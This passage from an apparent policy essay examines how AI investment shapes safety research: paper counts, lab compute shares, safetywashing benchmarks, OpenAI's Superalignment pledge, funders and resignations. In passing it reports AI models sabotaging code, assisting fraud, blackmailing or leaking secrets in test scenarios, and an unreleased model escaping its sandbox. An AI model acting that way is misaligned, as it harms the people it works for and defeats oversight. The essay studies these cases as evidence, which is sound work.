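The narrow definition excludes too much. The classifier gave each paper a single topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect lying may well be among the 657 and not the 34. Much of the work also never reaches these conferences. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting on their own in test scenarios, which a worst-case researcher would want to know about. It appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, so a count of accepted papers doesn't include it.

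The widest definition is certainly too wide. Interpretability includes papers on why a model gets sums wrong as well as papers on whether it hides its aims. Alignment training is even more mixed. Its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it then became a standard step in making chatbots that customers like. The number of preprints that mention it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and many of their authors were surely trying to build a better product.

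A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts also depends on how authors describe their work. An author who adds a sentence about risk to an abstract may move a paper into the safety class without changing the research. The scientists who protested against biodefence spending had the same difficulty when they searched grant summaries for disease names.

The mix of papers has shifted slightly toward worst-case research. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in 2020–2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were almost no papers on scheming, monitoring or tests for dangerous capabilities at first, but more have appeared since. Control and model organisms, the topics that deal most directly with a misaligned system, still have only 14 papers between them in eight years.

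### What the laboratories publish

Research from the companies that build the most advanced models might show the balance between safety and capability more directly. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

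Anthropic's share was clearly falling, though many people in the field regard it as the most safety-minded of the three companies. OpenAI's was rising, and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. There were so few items that the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Finke said the exercise measured something accurately but that its connection to the real question was doubtful.

Readers soon found reasons to distrust Finke's analysis. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on the Alignment Science Blog, which Finke had not searched, so moving safety work there would look like a decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The items counted also differ, since a company's index may include minor papers that the company would never put on its front page.

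The most damaging objection was that laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, but are often willing to publish safety work. Finke had assumed that they would at least publish successful capability research some months later. If the objection is right, safety's share of published research overstates its share of all research at every laboratory, and greater secrecy about capabilities would raise the published share even if nobody did more safety research. The conference count has the same weakness, because it also omits unpublished work. Some of the rise from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent may therefore come from companies that have stopped publishing, though secrecy can't explain the rise in the number of safety papers from 9 to 999.

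### How many people, and at what price

Headcounts have grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

These figures are one person's guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. They assume each organisation was always its present size, which makes the early counts too high. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic AI risk then, while the model gives about 50. Another noticed that every revision had raised the earlier figures and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

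The author's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21 per cent a year. A reader who compared this with other data thought that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. At those rates, between 2022 and 2025 safety staff would have grown by a factor of 1.8 and capability staff by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, so safety's share of staff would have fallen by between a fifth and a third. Safety's share of conference papers rose sixfold over the same period.

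Safety papers increased about 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of listed technical staff only doubled. Those staff can't have become seven times as productive, so most of the extra papers must come from people who are not on the list, such as doctoral students in ordinary machine-learning departments. Many of the papers have no link to a safety organisation, which fits this explanation. Secrecy at the laboratories accounts for some of the rest.

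The latest count of safety staff at AI laboratories comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

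The 2025 list has only about 105 people at the same companies, including 25 at OpenAI. OpenAI no doubt hired in the meantime, but an eightfold difference within about six months more likely comes from different definitions. Olson's total probably includes people who handle everyday problems such as abusive use, whereas the list counts teams that do safety research full-time. The denominator is also broad, because it includes sales staff and lawyers. So 3.4 per cent is not the share of research staff who work on safety, and the share of all staff who work on catastrophic misalignment must be smaller.

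The boom could do the most harm through pay. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives ballpark figures of about $50,000 a year for a postdoc, around a million dollars for most researchers at a leading laboratory, and more than $30 million for a few stars. The figures cover AI researchers in general and don't separate out safety staff. At these rates, a $10 million grant from an independent funder would pay 200 postdocs for a year, or ten people at the laboratory rate. That 20-to-1 gap is far larger than the 25 per cent rise in pay in the wage model.

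High pay at AI laboratories need not reduce the total number of safety researchers, because someone who leaves a charity for a laboratory's safety team still works on safety. But the laboratory then sets the research questions, much as the genome institute did for its ethicists. The total falls only when people leave for capability work or never enter safety, and none of these counts measures how often that happens.

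AI safety organisations have plenty of beginners to choose from but can't find enough experienced researchers to supervise them. Training fellowships in the field expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025, and many accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The biomedical boom similarly produced many more postdocs but hardly any more senior scientists. If laboratory salaries are crowding out independent safety research, they are probably drawing away senior researchers, whom both laboratories and independent organisations want, and losing even a few could leave many beginners without a supervisor.

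### Safety work that tracks capability

A rise in safety papers would matter much less if many of them described ordinary improvements as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this charge in *Safetywashing* and tested it. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting a technique as safety research when it does not improve safety more than it improves everything else.

The researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling every column to the same average and spread, they found the weighting of the tests, p, along which the models differed most (the first principal component). The weighted total Bp gives each model a single capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's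 ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A rank correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5 per cent, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

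| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
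| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, reports that about half of the benchmarks had a high correlation. Small choices could decide the result, such as how to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with plain accuracy because it also rewards right answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1 per cent correlation.

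A high correlation doesn't mean that the property is unimportant, since people are better off with models that repeat fewer falsehoods, however this comes about. Ren and colleagues object that developers would get the improvement anyway by training bigger models, so research aimed at it adds nothing to safety. The same test applies to a set-aside, which adds to research only if it supports work that would not have happened otherwise. But the method compares whole models, and the developers with the most money may also do the most safety training, which would produce some correlation even if the training worked.

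Alignment training and scalable oversight, where Ren and colleagues found some of the highest correlations, make up 27 per cent of the safety papers in the conference count. That share is a rough guide to how much of the literature is open to the charge, but not to whether any given paper deserves it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues later ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently, so safety benchmarks do not all measure the same thing, whether capability or anything else. When the bias benchmark BBQ was scored by accuracy, its results resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model, and Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind's use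 of its easier half.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as agents, which is closer to the worst case. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60). But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). This second correlation weakened to −0.16 in a wider sample of 40 models, though the margin of error still included −0.44. Models from different developers also behaved differently at similar levels of knowledge, which suggests that a company's training choices matter.

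The tests can be weak. In one, models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering behaviours such as honesty, resistance to manipulation, acceptance of correction and scheming. Models that did well on one behaviour mostly did well on the others, apart from self-preservation. Petrova and Burden's use of one format and one judge throughout may explain why this appears to contradict Desai and colleagues, who found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agree more than benchmarks on the same subject. Larger models did not always behave better. Mistral's largest model scored 2.92 out of 5, below the company's small one at 3.05.

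Together, these tests support the charge of safetywashing for benchmarks that measure what a model knows, but much less so for benchmarks that measure how it behaves under pressure. Research on catastrophic misalignment is mostly about behavior under pressure. More capable models don't reliably behave better, so this research needs dedicated funding.

### Whether it trains people for harder questions

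Safety research that mostly improves products may still train people who later work on the worst cases. Someone who has spent a year attacking chatbots has most of the skills needed to test an agent for blackmail. Scientists in the NIH study would change subject only for a great deal of money, but moving from red-teaming to research on scheming is a smaller change than moving from studying clouds to studying famine.

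There is some evidence that fellowships lead people into safety research. MATS, a fellowship that trains junior safety researchers, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded organisations. Lynch did the work on sabotage and fraud as an Anthropic fellow, with co-authors from Anthropic, MATS and the UK's AI Security Institute, so company money helped pay for a study of misalignment by someone early in this line of work.

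But people who apply to MATS mostly care about the subject already, and they may never have been mainstream researchers. The reply needs evidence on researchers who began with robustness or alignment training, and nobody seems to have tracked them. The conference papers and the classifier's labels are public, so one could take everyone who published on robustness in 2020–2022 and count how many had written about scheming or control by 2026.

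Some critics think the training does harm. One reader of Finke's count held that none of the companies' safety work could prevent a catastrophe, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because lobbying to shut the companies down would be easier. On that view, more safety staff at the laboratories would make things worse even if all of them studied misalignment. This view rests on a prediction about politics that none of these counts can test.

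### What caused the growth

At least three things besides company spending on capabilities could explain the rise in safety papers: better models to study, philanthropic funding and public alarm. Timing doesn't distinguish between them, because ChatGPT simultaneously gave researchers something to study, frightened people and made funders more willing to pay. Safety's share of papers rose from 1.0 per cent in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 4.2 per cent in 2024. That delay is about what one would expect given the time it takes to run experiments and get a paper accepted.

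Growth was concentrated in interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming of chatbots, which all need a capable language model to experiment on. Wang and colleagues, who list themselves as independent researchers, tested models from nine developers over the internet. No independent group could have built even one of those models. Researchers also couldn't have observed agents sabotaging code before agents could write it. This research therefore benefits directly from investment in capabilities, as nuclear-winter research benefited from NCAR's climate model, but on a larger scale.

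Better models can't be the whole explanation, though. They are just as useful for studying discrimination, yet AI ethics' share of papers barely changed in the *Whose Safety?* tally. Ethics had less room to grow, since researchers were already studying biased systems before chatbots. Still, something drew researchers with new models towards safety in particular, and alarm, money and jobs are the obvious candidates.

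Philanthropy's direct role looks modest. Coefficient Giving appears, under its old name, in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 5 per cent, and the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10. Its spending on technical safety peaked in 2021, when the three conferences together accepted 31 safety papers. Grants take years to turn into papers, and early grants may have trained people who later taught others, so the acknowledgements understate its influence. But that influence would have to be very indirect for donors to deserve credit for most of the 804 papers in 2026 that had no detected link to any safety funder or organisation.

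Alarm is harder to trace than funding because nobody records it in a paper's acknowledgements. If it were the main cause, one might expect more papers on the frightening questions and fewer on training methods. Alarm could also have an indirect effect by making safety a respectable topic, so that a student who likes studying the inner workings of models now writes "safety" in the abstract and reviewers no longer object.

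Which of these was strongest matters less than it seems for the question of crowding in. Companies' heavy spending on capabilities produced the models and much of the alarm, so if either one led to the papers, mainstream money crowded safety research in. Philanthropy is the only alternative explanation, and only to the extent that donors would have given the same sums without the boom. A smaller boom would therefore probably have meant fewer safety papers of almost every kind, including the 48 on scheming, control and model organisms.

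Theory is the most likely exception. Before the boom, much of the research on catastrophic misalignment was mathematical or philosophical and didn't require AI models. The conference count includes only 27 papers on agent foundations, though theorists often publish elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on agent foundations for about a decade, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, though its reasons may have had little to do with money. Still, a young researcher who might once have gone into theory can now run an experiment on a real model in an afternoon, and will then have far more employers to choose from.

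## AI: compute and access inside the laboratories

Anyone can learn a lot from an AI model's answers, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model hides its aims also needs to inspect its internal workings, train altered copies and test versions the company has not released. Only the company's staff and the few outsiders it admits can do all of this. They get the model for free because investment in capabilities has already paid for it.

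Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but experiments on it need chips that its developer could use for other work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its public share sale, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". According to the passages quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic moves compute between research, model development, customers and internal use, and customers have historically wanted more than it could supply.

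### Who gives up the chips

The economist Li Gan built the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to work out whether extra chips for safety should come from customers or from capability research. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate the programming side of AI research to the first that outperforms the best human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Throughout this period in the model, the laboratory gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

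The rate of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the chips devoted to it. Halving capability research's share therefore slows progress by 29 per cent at first. The total number of chips keeps growing, which limits the delay, and the period lasts 22 months instead of 18. Half of the usual monthly growth in safety knowledge, S, needs no dedicated chips, since the laboratory learns from watching the models it has already released. The other half is proportional to the square root of safety's share of chips, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up the growth of S by only about a fifth.

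The danger in any month is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k is the danger of each step up to a stronger one. Both rise with capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and the reduction lasts, so knowledge gained early lowers all later danger. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is 1 − e^(−H).

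Gan then lets a regulator take chips for safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the period.

| Source of the extra safety chips | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
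| Customers, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research, at a constant rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last row applies only if customers could not use the chips released from capability research when the period ends. A twelve-stage plan, which starts with more than a third of all chips assigned to safety, lowers the probability to 51 per cent.

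Taking chips from customers for safety research does not change when each new level of capability arrives, but the laboratory knows more about safety by then. Taking them from capability research also slows progress, which leaves more time to learn before each level but means people spend more months living with each dangerous model. On balance, a percentage point of chips taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than one taken from customers.

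But the delay also hurts customers, because both better models and the chips that capability research will free when it ends reach them later. Which source is better therefore depends on how much of the laboratory's compute customers could use after that point. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent, the regulator should take chips from them now, and if they could use less, it should take them from capability research. Customers' share could fall on either side of this threshold, since it would be 95 per cent if they could use all the freed chips and would stay at 45 per cent if they could use none.

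This answer depends heavily on its assumptions. If the value of extra service to customers falls faster than Gan assumes, the threshold rises to 240 per cent, so capability research should always be worthwhile. The same is true if capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of the chips. Anthropic may be past that point, since its accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

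The catastrophe probabilities depend on assumed starting risks. The 75 per cent starting risk is an unmeasured figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same plan lowers a starting risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. In each case the plan removes just under half of the total hazard, H, so that fraction is the model's real result. The fraction also depends on a judgement, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the danger continued after the 18 months, the plan the model selects for the same budget would leave the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent.

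The model also takes the total number of chips as given, so it can guide how to divide them but can't show whether crowding in occurs. Customers pay for next year's chips, so a laboratory that cut their share of its chips from 45 to 35 per cent would lose revenue and might later have fewer chips for everything, including safety.

Competition makes any voluntary division harder to keep. In a companion model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. They finish in 18 months, or in 69 months under a rule that limits capability research at all three. That rule would cut the risk from 75 to 4 per cent, whereas requiring each laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety would cut it to 54 per cent. These numbers depend on the same assumed hazards. The more general result is that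 restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

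The pledge was for a fixed amount, though it sounded like a share that would grow with the company. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled annually. At that rate, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the total three years later. A dollar also buys more computing each year, so the pledge would be an even smaller fraction of the company's computing.

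The team does not seem to have received even that. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. About six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20 per cent. Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Quartz reported. Some of Fortune's sources said that access worsened after Sutskever led a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the problems were older. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

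OpenAI disputed this account in 2024, writing to US senators that its pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was keeping the pledge. But the original announcement had named a narrower purpose, aligning superintelligent AI. Under the wider definition, the company could count everyday safety work, including work it would have done anyway, as NIAID could with its biodefence budget. The low figures come from mostly anonymous sources, not from OpenAI's accounts. Still, Leike made his complaint under his own name, and OpenAI's reply does not contradict it, since the company could have met its wider pledge while refusing chips to his team.

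OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its general research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible merit in the move but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may find it easier to influence that model, but they also have to compete for chips project by project, without a budget of their own.

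### Compute for safety in 2026

In 2024 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The only recent figure from a leading laboratory is from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

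The two percentages measure different things. The one-third figure from Bengio's group is a share of spending, including salaries, and also covers ethical use. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so a share of chips understates the effort. But the compute estimate covers one week, relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could, and doesn't separate catastrophic misalignment from everyday safety.

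Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is worth a lot of money. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You. If half of that went on research, 6 per cent of that half would be about $300 million in three months. In the whole of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes. The amount of compute used for safety has almost certainly grown enormously, whatever has happened to its share, and without the boom Anthropic would not have had so many chips to use.

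Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. The company's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is the same percentage that Superalignment never got, but the monitoring is not research, because it catches bad behaviour by models already in use. Researchers may learn from what it catches, but it leaves fewer chips for experiments on why models misbehave.

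Formal commitments in 2026 mostly lack numbers. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising layers of safety controls and audits. The accord reserves no compute for safety research and sets no limit on the speed of development. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic ruled out slowing down on its own in the filing and made any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry.

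The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how compliance with such a rule might be checked. A company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had labelled as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would verify everything. Any job that improves capability at all would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The nanotechnology programme lacked a strict definition of this kind, applied from outside.

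Dean and Larsen think with extra precautions an auditor could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. They designed the scheme to verify a large slowdown. In their example of one, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, which an auditor could easily see. But in their example of an ordinary disclosure, non-capability research takes only 4 per cent of compute. If the 6 per cent is a share of all compute, a company could misreport its whole safety programme within the margin of error.

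### Whether safety researchers should stay

Companies control the chips and the models, so safety researchers disagree about whether to work for them. Bengio (2026) made the case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October. He thinks the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win before a less responsible rival does, because he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the systems they are racing to develop. He asks researchers to join organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal.

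His letter followed a series of resignations. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to his statement in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). His departure therefore took someone away from capability research without reducing safety research. Joe Benton faced a harder choice because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explains that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and that the public could not tell if one of them lost control of its systems. He left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

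Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. As a rough estimate, if safety research followed the same formula, a researcher who moved to an organisation with a tenth as much compute per person would get about a third as much done. The real loss is probably smaller, since safety research usually needs less compute, and it may be close to nothing for people who study theory or policy.

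Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October 2026, and Bengio hopes to raise billions more. The commitment is less than the roughly $300 million that Anthropic may spend on safety compute in a quarter, but LawZero chooses all of its own questions. Critics of its plan to build safer AI from scratch say the leading models advance so quickly, and cost so much to match, that the safer version may arrive too late.

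Outsiders also have more access than they used to. Bengio said in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that his group used the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He said such models speed up safety research but also let bad actors strip out the safety training. Companies have also begun to let outside assessors examine their strongest unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced the first "embedded assessments", in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure place on its premises (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

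These arrangements weaken the argument that only employees can study the best models, but mainly for testing. An outside assessor can check whether a finished model deceives people, but changing how the company trains the next one still requires someone inside the company, as does a long research project that needs thousands of chips.

Companies limit what both groups can publish. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover publication, disclosure periods and "cool off" periods. METR used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge the evidence themselves. Some people who left OpenAI had also signed agreements not to criticise it, and many feared losing their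 shares until the company confirmed in 2024 that it would not cancel them.

Influence is the hardest advantage to demonstrate. Anthropic reports in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep up, and its safety staff presumably contributed to those decisions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several key employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs, so people at Anthropic can criticise the race openly. But OpenAI's best-known safety team could not get the chips it had been promised, even though the chief scientist co-led it, and the company slowed its training only after a model escaped.

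Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people may take their place. Whether that happens depends on how easily the company can replace them. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a company that loses one will probably hire someone with less experience, and its next model may be somewhat less safe. An outside group that gains one can train several beginners. Such moves leave total safety research about the same, or a little lower if the researchers lose access to chips, but more of it goes to questions that a company would rather not fund. The case for leaving is strongest for capability researchers like Coxon and for people who want to check the companies' claims, and weakest for those whose experiments need the company's unreleased models and many chips.

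### Spillover in both directions

Safety research often improves products, as training on people's ratings did for chatbots. Monitoring may have a similar effect, since businesses will hesitate to hand work to AI agents that nobody watches. Companies have their own reasons to pay for such work, so a boom is most likely to crowd in this kind of safety research. Research into whether a model is hiding its aims may produce nothing a company can sell, and finding hidden aims could even delay a release.

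Research that serves both safety and capability is also hard to regulate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator who has to fix each use's share of the chips before knowing how well safety research works. If safety research doesn't advance capability, not knowing this raises catastrophe risk by at most 0.15 percentage points, for the same limit on customers' losses. If it might advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed chips. This is because useful safety research brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service they gave up, so a regulator who knew the research would work could have reserved more chips for safety.

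Dean and Larsen would settle such cases by counting all dual-purpose work as capability research. That closes a loophole, but it would also penalise a company for safety research that improves capabilities. Under a cap on capability research, a promising alignment method of this kind would compete for chips with the training of stronger models.

AI systems that do research create spillover in the other direction. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家. The estimate relies on Claude's own ratings. Safety teams can use the same model to write code, run experiments and read transcripts, so investment in capabilities also speeds up safety research.

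AI may not benefit safety and capability research equally. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts it below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and those chips account for much of the gain. In his formula, AI that quadruples the effective number of researchers only roughly doubles their output if the number of chips stays the same. If the chips quadruple too, output quadruples. If Claude gave safety and capability teams the same fourfold boost but the company quadrupled the chips only for capability, capability research would speed up fourfold and safety research a little more than twofold. Safety would then fall behind even though AI had made its researchers more productive.

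## AI: safety research paid for by AI wealth

Safety researchers who leave AI companies for independent groups need money for salaries and computing time. That money increasingly comes from founders, employees and early investors who became rich through investment in AI capabilities and give part of their wealth to research on how AI could go wrong. Technology fortunes also fund research on solar geoengineering, but those donors made their money outside climate policy. Donors who own shares in AI companies have more to give when investment in AI rises, but safety researchers also become more expensive to hire at those times.

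Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has money from both AI and other sources. Most of it comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

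### The funders in 2026

These are best guesses, made in the summer of 2026 from grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, of what the larger private funders give to AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
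| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Some of the 2026 figures are little more than extrapolation. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, had directed about $177 million by June, and the estimate doubles that. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had announced only that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). That programme covers keeping AI models under control, engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. If the four subjects received equal shares of $250 million, model safety would get about $60 million.

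The rows also overlap because some funders give through others. With this double counting, they total about $535 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from three-quarters to a little over half, but only if the newer funders spend as much as expected.

Coefficient Giving has used the figure of $1 billion for three different things. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives just over $1 billion as its total for all causes in 2025. In July 2026 it promised $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, up from an earlier promise of $175 million (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026)). The AI figure is separate from both. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in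 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

The $400 million estimate for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, probably because it counts every public grant from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Journalists' figure of $2 billion for the organization's 2026 total across all causes looks slightly low, since the two $1 billion sums alone add up to that and biosecurity had received another $150 million. None of these figures counts only money for work on catastrophic misalignment. All of them are commitments, and some of the money will take years to spend, such as a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI that covers three years.

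AI wealth can explain only part of this growth so far. Coefficient Giving reported that the assets available to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, rose by about 50 per cent between the end of 2023 and late 2025, but its AI commitments will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The rest comes from a decision to spend faster. Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress in AI, record revenue growth at the leading companies and the expected arrival of new donors, for whom it wants to prepare the field. The boom therefore increased its giving through alarm about AI and the expectation of new donors, as well as through wealth. But Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015, so some of the money would have come without the boom.

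### From share prices to grants

Much larger sums may follow. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated the charitable assets that two AI companies had created by May 2026:

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their stake, taken as 13% of a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
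| Anthropic's employees | an earlier estimate, raised to match the higher valuation | about $60 billion |

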